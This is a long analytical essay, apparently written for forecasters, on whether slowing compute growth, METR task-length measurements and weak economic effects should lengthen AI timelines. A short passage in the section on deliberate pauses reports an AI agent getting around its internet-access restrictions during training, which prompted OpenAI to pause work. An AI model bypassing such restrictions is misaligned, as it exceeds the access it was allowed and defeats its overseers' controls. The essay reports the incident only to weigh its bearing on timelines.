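2. Algorithms improve through experiments. Their growth rate is proportional to *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*, where *E* is experiment compute, *A* is the quality of the algorithms, and *λ* and *β* are positive constants. More experiments speed up improvement, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find.
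3. If experiment compute grows steadily, the growth rate of the algorithms settles at the level where the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast. That level is *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of experiment compute. The adjustment takes months.
4. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of the total, then growth of time horizon = *ε* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of research compute. Here *ε* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.
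5. Both growth rates have been constant, so *ε* must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Halving a growth rate in this sense means taking the square root of the yearly multiple, so compute that had been growing fourfold a year would only double each year.

Two steady trends are weak evidence that one causes the other, because anything else that grew steadily in those years would fit just as well. The causal claim comes from steps 1 and 2, which are assumptions. Whitfill and colleagues tested one consequence of them on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, model families whose members share the same methods but differ in training compute. A single value of *ε* fitted both families fairly well. They estimate it at about 0.45, which means that ten times the training compute with unchanged algorithms multiplies the time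 horizon by about 2.8. They don't consider the test decisive, since it covers only two families and the gains seemed to level off in the largest models.

One forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which spending grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In that forecast, the slowdown delays the point at which agents complete one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. It delays 80% reliability on the same tasks by about seven years.

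Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. Suppose the doubling time of the time horizon goes from 7 months to 14. A milestone four doublings away then arrives 28 months late, and one eight doublings away arrives 56 months late. If the levelling-off in the largest models is real, the delays are longer. In a version that allows for it, one-week tasks at 50% reliability arrive seven years late, compared with two years in the main version. All these delays depend on a slowdown that starts around 2028, so nothing in 2026 could confirm or refute them.

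### Why larger investments take longer

In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, gave a reason to expect growth in computing power to slow. Nobody knows how much the next tenfold increase in compute will earn, and it costs too much to gamble on, so investors build in stages and check the returns from each before paying for the next. Each stage also takes longer than the last, because larger amounts of compute depend on things that are slower to build.

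| What a company has to do | Its investment in compute | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

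Lead times in the table grow by about a year for each tenfold increase in investment. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and this was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expected longer lead times to delay it until around 2035. They acknowledged that the effect could be half as large and that determined builders can beat normal lead times, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

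The construction times have held up fairly well. Epoch AI now gives 2.1 years as the typical time to build a gigawatt site, which draws as much power as a million American homes. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that a site Amazon was building for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, would pass one gigawatt in January 2026, and xAI's Colossus 2 in February. Later power estimates from Epoch AI imply that New Carlisle reached a gigawatt by late March and Colossus 2 by mid-June. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the power capacity of the computers at 1,037 megawatts for New Carlisle, 946 for Colossus 2 and 824 for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Cooling and other overheads add 20–40%, so the total for each site was above a gigawatt.

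The predicted slowdown has not appeared. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Edelman and Ho used Meta's Hyperion data center as an example of a four- to five-year lead time. It should now have the computing power of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 AI chips by January 2028, about two years sooner than they expected. The slowdown may have failed to appear partly because investors did not have to wait for the returns from each stage. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and in April it signed for several more gigawatts of computing capacity.

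Construction schedules for 2027 do suggest slower growth. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 held the record in November 2026 with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Hyperion is scheduled to reach 3.7 million in January 2028, which implies a doubling about every eleven months. Growth could still be faster if someone builds as fast as xAI has, or if companies spread training runs over several sites. The slowest row of the table, new chip factories, also remains untested.

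### Whether better software can make up for fewer chips

Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of their equation for algorithmic progress. They acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. People with short timelines often expect something close to that, so a model that excludes it cannot settle whether they are right.

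An appendix adds human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI were growing about 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But research done by AI could grow much faster than a human staff. With the appendix's parameters and compute growing fourfold a year, research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to cancel out a halving of compute growth. That is conceivable, since Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the computing power behind it grew 2.6-fold, and the agents themselves improved as well. It is less clear that more labour would help when chips are scarce. The appendix's formula lets labour replace experiments without limit, whereas a real team with ten times the staff and no more chips might spend most of its time waiting to use them.

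In October 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Globaia's summary, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. This is some evidence that the pace of progress is not strictly proportional to compute growth. It is much weaker evidence that progress would continue if compute growth slowed, since Anthropic's compute spending was still growing about fourfold a year.

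A published analysis using the AI Futures Model compares a company whose computing power stays frozen with one cut to a tenth as much, to estimate how much longer the smaller company takes to get from one capability milestone to the next. The smaller company keeps its best model, because the cut doesn't undo past training. But each new month of training adds only a tenth as much as before, and the company can run fewer experiments to improve its software. It also needs better software than its rival to reach the same capability level with fewer chips, and each further improvement is harder to find.

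In the simplified version of the model, these effects combine into one formula:

slowdown = 10^((*a* + *b*) / (1 + *b*))

Here *a* measures how strongly research output depends on compute, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (in proportion), and *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 1, the smaller company takes 5.6 times as long. It would take 3.2 times as long if ideas never got harder to find, and ten times as long if they got harder extremely quickly. Simulations using the modellers' own range of guesses give a median of about six times as long, with an 80% range from 3.5 to 8. At the median, progress that takes one year on frozen compute would take about six years on a tenth of it.

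So software can keep improving without more chips, but in this model the speed depends heavily on how many chips there are. This result depends on the model's assumption that experiments are the main bottleneck once AI does the research. The modellers estimated the strength of that bottleneck by polling AI researchers rather than measuring it.

A slowdown in growth also takes years to open a gap that large. If a company's compute doubles every year instead of quadrupling, it has half of what it would have had after one year, a quarter after two, and a tenth after 3.3. If growth slows in 2028, the gap reaches tenfold in 2031. By then AI may already have taken over AI research, and in most simulations behind *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), most of the progress towards human-level AI comes from software. The software argument is therefore strong for somebody who expects AI to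 automate research by 2028, but weak for somebody who expects that in the mid-2030s, after years of slower growth.

### Physical limits, local bans and deliberate pauses

The implications of a slowdown for timelines also depend on its cause. Physical limits on chips and power would be the strongest evidence for longer timelines, because they affect every company and take years to remove. In October 2026, research firms at an industry forum reported that investment in US data centres was still accelerating. But they saw obstacles in power and the electricity grid, construction speed, immature technologies and funding, as well as in chips, according to Liu's *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (2026). An August case study of Anthropic, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

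Reports of delayed projects are a poor guide to these limits, and it is safer to count the capacity that opens. Early in 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30–50% of the large data centres due that year to be late, as Latitude Media reported. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) added that up to 11 gigawatts of the planned capacity showed no sign of construction. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, replied that Sightline's estimate of planned US capacity was wrong by multiples. Even if Sightline was right, delays can coincide with record additions of capacity, as they did in 2025, when 26% of the projects due were late.

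Customer demand can also reduce the computing power available for research. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that the world's capacity to produce AI output was growing 3–4 times a year while demand was growing about tenfold. A company that moved chips from research to serving paying customers would slow its research even if its total compute kept growing.

Physical limits on computing power affect AI capabilities only after a long lag. A data centre takes about two years to build, and a training run there could take another nine months, so a collapse in construction starts would take almost three years to have its full effect on new models. A fall in chip sales would affect them sooner, probably within about a year, because data centres usually start using new chips within about three months.

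Political limits have so far been local. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, counted 27 measures approved on 3 November that limit data centres or express opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, notes that 21 of the 41 contests were in Ohio and that some of the bans there apply only to sites using more than 25 megawatts. The largest AI sites use about forty times that, so even a partial ban keeps them out of a town. But these votes should hardly change forecasts, because developers can go to another town and a gigawatt site not yet started would not open before late 2028. A state-wide or national halt to construction would be much more serious, and it is no longer far-fetched. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans supported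 a temporary ban on new data centres.

Deliberate pauses take effect fastest and are the easiest to reverse. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped a training run after an AI agent got around its restrictions on internet access. The company then also paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet*, 2026). OpenAI later said the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. Those eleven days are about 7% of the time training compute takes to double, and other companies carried on. A longer-lasting change is OpenAI's decision to train its frontier models without live internet access, reported in Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

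The pause is weak evidence for long timelines. The company stopped because a model was capable enough to get past its controls, which is, if anything, more likely under short timelines. The pause is more relevant to another assumption in Hobbhahn's plan, that no company will be willing to stop racing. A year-long industry-wide pause would delay transformative AI. But if companies kept installing chips during it, they would restart with far more compute than before and might recover part of the lost time. A planner could count on the extra time only while the agreement to pause seemed likely to hold.

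### Readings that would favour longer timelines

It is reasonable to take notice if compute growth halves, because in Whitfill and colleagues' model this also halves the growth of the time horizon. The readings below apply the square-root rule to the latest figures.

| Measure | Latest yearly growth | Reading that favours longer timelines | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power of each leading company | About 4 times at OpenAI through 2025 | 2 times or less for a year, at several companies | The chips may be serving customers |
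| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | Below about 1.6 times for a year | Sales dip between chip generations |
| Training compute of the largest models | 5 times | Below about 2.2 times | Companies keep it secret and can take chips from experiments |

Any of these readings would justify only a small change in the forecast if AI were sharply speeding up AI research at the time, and a larger change if it were not.

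The lag also limits how much this signpost can change anyone's timelines. A planner might give a 30% chance to transformative AI within two years and another 30% to the three years after that. A collapse in construction starts would barely change the probability for the first two years. Even if it pushed all of the later 30% past the five-year mark, the probability of transformative AI within five years would still be 30%. The planner in the earlier example should redirect new commitments below one third and abandon an existing plan below one quarter, so at 30% the next grant should go elsewhere but the team should stay on its current work.

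## The length of tasks that AI agents can complete

The time horizon measures AI ability more directly than computing power does, because computing power is only an input and nobody knows exactly how much ability a given amount of it will produce. The time horizon is also a broader signpost, since it should eventually grow more slowly if AI progress slows for any reason, such as a shortage of chips or of new ideas. But it is harder to interpret, because it is a statistical estimate that depends on which tasks are in the test.

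### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in March 2025, using tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program scores the result as a pass or a fail. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the average. AI agents then try each task several times. For every model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time *t*:

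chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, *h* was about 12 hours and *β* about 0.6, so the 80% time horizon was roughly 70 minutes.

A 12-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent with that time horizon could not necessarily stand in for an employee for a day and a half, because the people METR timed were new to each project, like a freelancer or a recent hire. Somebody who already knew the code would have needed less time. Success also varies a lot between tasks of similar length. When GPT-5 had a time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, it always succeeded on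 about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From a seven-month doubling to a 3.6-month one

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the length of tasks that 14 models can complete. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at seven months, but growth in recent years looked faster.

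| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, larger suite | Yearly growth, larger suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The trend depends heavily on the choice of starting year and tasks. On the larger task suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. These revisions make the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

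*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting in The Information that the doubling time was about 3.6 months, or 110 days, by November 2026. That is faster growth than the 131-day doubling time since 2023, but slower than the 89-day doubling time since 2024. Neither comparison is reliable, because METR had changed the tasks again and tested newer models. Estimates for a single year are even less reliable. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Five months later, both of METR's estimates for the whole period since 2024 were shorter than either of these.

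### How METR ran out of hard tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none longer than 30 hours. METR had times from successful human attempts for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the suite nearly saturated.

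*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the length of tasks Opus 4.6 can complete. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry found that reasonable choices in the statistical analysis could change the time horizon estimate substantially. He tried leaving out the 34 tasks that METR had published, in case models had seen them in training. The time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the excluded tasks included a handful of optimisation problems on which the model had done very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on the tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

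Barry also recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This better record lowered its 50% time horizon from 12 hours to nine, but nearly doubled its 80% time horizon. The fitted curve has to be shallow to allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, and a shallow curve also predicts more success on very long ones. Removing the easy failures makes the curve steeper. With enough long tasks, the data would constrain that end of the curve and this effect would largely disappear.

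In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of 16 hours or more, and noted that it considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The test therefore couldn't show whether growth had slowed since Opus 4.6. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months apart, the time horizon had risen from about five hours to 12, a doubling every two months. METR published the Mythos result two and a half months after the one for Opus 4.6, so treating it as exactly 16 hours would imply a doubling every six months, even if the true growth was faster.

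Saturation is the most important way this signpost can mislead, because it flattens the curve just as a real slowdown would. METR's plot stopped at Mythos Preview and was not updated until November, so for six months planners could not have used the field's best-known measure of progress to detect a slowdown or rule one out.

### What the November suite repaired

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In the post's full title, they add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The replacement suite has tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal puts the length of task that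 recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish at about one working week.

That result fits the earlier trend, since doubling every 3.6 months from 16 hours in May gives 40 hours in late September. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though the 16-hour figure was itself unreliable.

Adding longer tasks should also make the estimates more precise. In January, when METR increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

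The repaired suite may not stay reliable for long. The January suite became unreliable for the best model in just over three months. If growth continues at the November rate, the length of tasks the best agents can complete will rise from 40 hours to 160 in about seven months, and METR will then need tasks of several hundred hours. Timing people on tasks that long is hardly practical. METR has typically collected about four attempts per task, so 30 tasks of 160 hours each would take 19,200 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. METR will therefore probably have to estimate how long the longest tasks take people, and estimates are less accurate than measured times.

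The November suite also doesn't show how far the trend extends beyond work that a program can score. METR included some tasks that require judgement, and models still fall short on them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

### How long a slowdown would take to show

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours, and growth then slows from doubling every 3.6 months to the old rate of doubling every seven months. After a year, the time horizon would be about 52 hours, roughly a third of the 161 hours it would have reached on the faster trend.

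A factor of three can be hard to notice because the measurement errors are of similar size. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from less than half the estimate to five and a half times it. With the same proportions, the interval for a model measured at 52 hours would run from 23 to 286 hours, and the fast trend's 161 hours would fall well inside it. Barry describes a factor of two in each direction as more usual. That interval would run from 26 to 104 hours, which would rule out the fast trend for that one model.

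A slowdown is easier to detect from several models than from one. The table below assumes that a new leading model appears every two months, starting when growth slows, and that the growth rate is estimated by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon. The last two columns show the difference between the old and slower growth rates, in standard errors of the fitted rate. Two standard errors is the usual minimum for calling a difference real.

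| Months since the slowdown | Leading models | 3.6-month doubling | 7-month doubling | Standard errors, if single results are good to a factor of two | Standard errors, if they are as uncertain as Opus 4.6's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 51 hours | 29 hours | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 7 | 161 hours | 52 hours | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 10 | 512 hours | 95 hours | 4.8 | 2.6 |

With a good task suite, detecting a real slowdown of this size would therefore take about a year and seven leading models. The slowdown would then be 2.8 standard errors, enough to pass the usual significance test about four times in five. With a suite as saturated as the one METR used for Opus 4.6, detecting it as reliably would take more than 18 months. With either suite, six months of disappointing results would be very weak evidence of a slowdown.

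The calculation treats each model's error as independent. In practice, METR tests all the models on the same tasks, so they share some of the error. This shared error cancels out in comparisons of growth rates, which would make a slowdown visible sooner. But companies release models irregularly, and some models are unusually good or bad for their date, which would make a slowdown harder to see.

The starting point of the fit matters too, because a new slowdown barely changes a growth rate measured over the whole period since the trend began. For example, three years at a 3.6-month doubling time followed by one year at seven months gives an average doubling time of 4.1 months. Detecting a change in the trend requires fitting the recent models separately and accepting the larger errors that come from having fewer data points.

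Growth sped up in 2024 by about as much as the slowdown considered here, which allows a comparison with a real case. METR suspected the speed-up in March 2025 but had data from only six models. Results from the larger suite supported this in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds a clear acceleration in several measures, around the time in 2024 when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Establishing a change of roughly this size therefore took between one and two years, which suggests that the table is not too pessimistic.

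Longer release delays can also look like a slowdown, because METR's plot covers public models. If companies began holding each new model back for six months longer than before, the public would see only six months of progress in the following year. On the fast trend, six months of progress is 1.7 doublings, so the year's data would match a seven-month doubling time. Growth would then return to its old pace, so a planner who suspects such delays should wait for a second year of data or look for evidence of which models companies are using internally.

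### Whether human time is a good measuring stick

Nathan Witkin's essay *Against the METR Graph*, published in January 2026, argues that METR's results deserve no weight. The figures for how long tasks take humans are a weak point. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25–40% under METR's usual method, though Barry is very unsure of the figure.

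Other corrections go the opposite way. METR averages only the successful attempts, leaving out people who tried and failed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted in late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) finds that counting those failures raises time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every time horizon by a factor of 2.3.

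These problems affect the doubling time much less. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every time horizon halves but the rate of growth stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Ignoring the results therefore seems too harsh when judging whether growth has slowed, though it is closer to right when judging whether agents can do 12-hour or 20-hour tasks.

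ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, the professionals' times on hard tasks would be too short compared with those on easy tasks, and time horizons would be growing faster than measured.

A more fundamental worry is that the time a task takes humans may not track how hard it is for AI. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two Berkeley statisticians, dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They used results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, and constrained the relationship with human time only by requiring longer tasks to be at least as hard as shorter ones. Estimated difficulty was almost flat between two and 30 minutes of human time, and rose fairly steadily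 elsewhere.

A small gain in ability greatly lengthens the time horizon of a model that is crossing the flat stretch. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. This mostly affects the estimates for models of the GPT-4 era, whose time horizons were between two and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the new and old methods give nearly the same curves. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They computed a direct score for each system's ability, and after rescaling, these scores matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly.

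The finding matters more for the future because nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the steady pattern to continue. If tasks of one to four weeks are much harder for AI than their length suggests, time horizons will grow more slowly even if ability keeps improving at the same pace. If difficulty barely rises over that range, time horizons will grow much faster. Planners can avoid mistaking these effects for changes in the pace of progress by tracking the ability score as well. A slowdown in both measures would be much better evidence of slowing progress than a slowdown in time horizons alone, though a planner who cares about when agents can do month-long projects should still take a slowdown in time horizons seriously.

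Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. If so, it cannot show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Time horizons partly avoid this objection because hours are a real unit, and the move from day-long to week-long tasks is meaningful however much ability changed in between. But the flat stretch shows that equal steps in hours need not be equal steps in ability, so the objection still applies to treating a longer doubling time as proof that AI research itself has slowed.

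The tasks are also cleaner than most real work. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically. METR has seen similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. In some areas, including video understanding, the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to whether AI can do it, so a planner should not assume METR's figures apply elsewhere.

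Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the time horizons Naam infers from the models' scores on other benchmarks are 33 times as long as the equivalent figure for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a milestone by five doublings, or about 18 months at the November rate, without changing the pace of growth. Naam also finds that between June and October, the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's models could handle grew far more slowly than the extrapolations predict. This would be more serious if it held up, but four months is too short to establish a trend, and employees may give better models harder work.

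### From task length to an Automated Coder

Kokotajlo has revised his target for an Automated Coder from an 80% time horizon of three working years to one year. When models will reach it depends on how fast time horizons grow. Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon was about a tenth of its 50% time horizon. If the same is true of models that now have a 50% time horizon of one 40-hour working week, their 80% time horizon is about four hours. Reaching a working year, or roughly 2,000 hours, would then require nine more doublings, which would take 32 months if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and 63 months if it doubles every seven months.

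Raising the required time horizon from one year to three adds 1.6 doublings, which take about six months on the fast trend and 11 months on the slow one. So the growth rate matters much more than whether the target is one year or three. This holds only if some finite time horizon is enough for an Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project came to doubt. If it had to succeed at software projects of any length, steady doubling would never be enough, and growth would have to keep accelerating.

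The project's current forecast does not depend on this extrapolation. Lifland and colleagues expect even the harder milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, to be reached well before the 32 months are up, largely because of METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up. Slower growth in time horizons would not directly refute that estimate, but it would be some evidence against it, because faster progress should enable agents to handle longer tasks.

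### How slow is slow enough

A return to a seven-month doubling time for task length would weaken the case for short timelines less than it may seem, because many people adopted short timelines when seven months was the measured trend. The table shows how long agents would take to reach tasks of one working year, starting from 40-hour tasks at 50% success and four-hour tasks at 80%.

| Doubling time from now on | One-year tasks at 50% success | One-year tasks at 80% success |
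|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 7 months | 3.3 years | 5.2 years |
| 11 months | 5.2 years | 8.2 years |

If the doubling time is seven months, whether agents reach the target within a five-year plan depends on how reliable they have to be, so timelines should lengthen somewhat. At 11 months, even the easier target falls outside the five years, so a doubling time that long or longer should lengthen timelines a great deal. Either estimate should cover at least a year and about seven leading models from more than one company, all tested on a single suite that still has many tasks they fail.

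A confirmed seven-month doubling is quite compatible with short timelines, so a likelihood ratio of two against them seems reasonable. For the planner who starts at 60%, that would lower the probability to 43%, which is not low enough to redirect new commitments in the earlier example. A confirmed 11-month doubling might justify a ratio of five. That would lower the probability to 23%, and the planner should then change the existing plan as well. Both ratios are judgements, and they should be smaller if AI is clearly speeding up AI research at the time or if the direct score for ability is still rising at its old pace.

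## High test scores without matching economic effects

METR measures time horizons on tasks that a program can score, and an agent could become very good at such tasks while remaining a poor employee. If models pass the hardest tests people can write while output, employment and productivity barely change, the tests may leave out abilities that transformative AI needs. A planner who adopted short timelines because of test scores would then have a reason to lengthen them.

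Another possible explanation is that AI already has the abilities but businesses have not yet reorganised to use them. This delay between AI becoming able to do some work and people widely using it is called diffusion lag. Missing abilities bear directly on when AI will be able to do more, while a lag reveals little about it. Both produce the same flat economic statistics, so a planner needs other evidence to tell them apart.

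### How wide the gap is

Tier 4, the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of them when the tier appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

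High scores on tests that imitate office work have also come without matching economic effects. Hundreds of experts helped OpenAI build GDPval from realistic tasks in a range of US occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 matched those experts soon after the test came out, while the economic impact of AI stayed muted.

The best-known economic studies found small effects. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI chatbots and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average. The study found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and its estimates ruled out effects larger than 1%.

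Young workers may be an exception. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, based on US payroll records. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the fall.

AI adoption has been quick but shallow. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) cites a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.1–0.9%. US productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next, so even a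 0.9% gain would have been undetectable in the national figures.

All these figures are old by the standards of the field. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, recounts that in December 2024 the best model could manage software tasks that take a person about 40 minutes. By November 2026 the best model could manage tasks that take about a working week. Comparing 2026 test scores with 2024 labour-market data therefore means comparing two different technologies, and part of the apparent gap comes from the time economists need to collect and publish data. This delay probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In October 2026 Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still thought that AI's economic impact was growing more slowly than its test scores.

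### Slow adoption or missing abilities

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, even if its abilities improve quickly. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little if they kept the old building and layout. The large gains came some forty years after the first power stations, when owners rebuilt factories around many small motors. A business adopting AI similarly has to work out which tasks to hand over, who checks the results and who is liable for mistakes.

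The rival explanation is that tests leave out complications of real work. Timothy B. Lee points out that in real workplaces one task depends on another, goals change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. These complications matter more for work that takes weeks than for work that takes hours, so test scores could become a worse guide as agents take on longer projects.

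Training can also make test scores rise faster than general ability, even if nobody cheats. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, works best on tasks like mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, rather than on tasks like choosing a research direction. A company therefore finds it easiest to improve its models on the kinds of tasks that are easiest to test.

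Missing abilities can also delay economic effects in a way that looks like slow adoption. Suppose a job has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the whole job without a mistake only 35% of the time, so someone has to check everything and the saving is small. At 99% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time and the employer can hand the job over. Hardly any of the economic value appears until the agent is highly reliable, so flat productivity this year is weak evidence about next year.

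Three kinds of observation help to separate the explanations:

| Observation | What slow adoption predicts | What missing abilities predict |
|---|---|---|
| Use inside AI companies, where barriers are low | Agents complete most work unaided | Staff use agents heavily but still have to check and finish the work |
| Whole jobs, judged by people | High success | Low success, even when tests of single tasks show high scores |
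| Change from one model to the next | Little change, because success on whole jobs is already high | Slow improvement if the missing abilities are hard to acquire, fast improvement if they are not |

### Whole jobs

The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents can complete entire freelance projects, such as an animated advertisement, a floor plan or a ring design. Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety, reports that human freelancers earned $143,991 for its 240 projects. At launch, the best agent completed six projects to a professional standard and would have earned $1,720. That is 2.5% of the projects but 1.2% of the money, so the projects it completed were mostly cheaper ones.

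These projects involve no adoption barriers. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what the professional delivered. The low success rate is therefore direct evidence that the agent lacks necessary abilities.

But the rate is rising quickly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, less than a year after the launch. The odds of success have risen about sevenfold since the launch. If they rose another fivefold, the best agent would complete half of all projects, and at the same pace that would take less than another year. However, two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the testers also improved the set-up. Agents now have up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticises their work, and Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project,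 while other models had $50.

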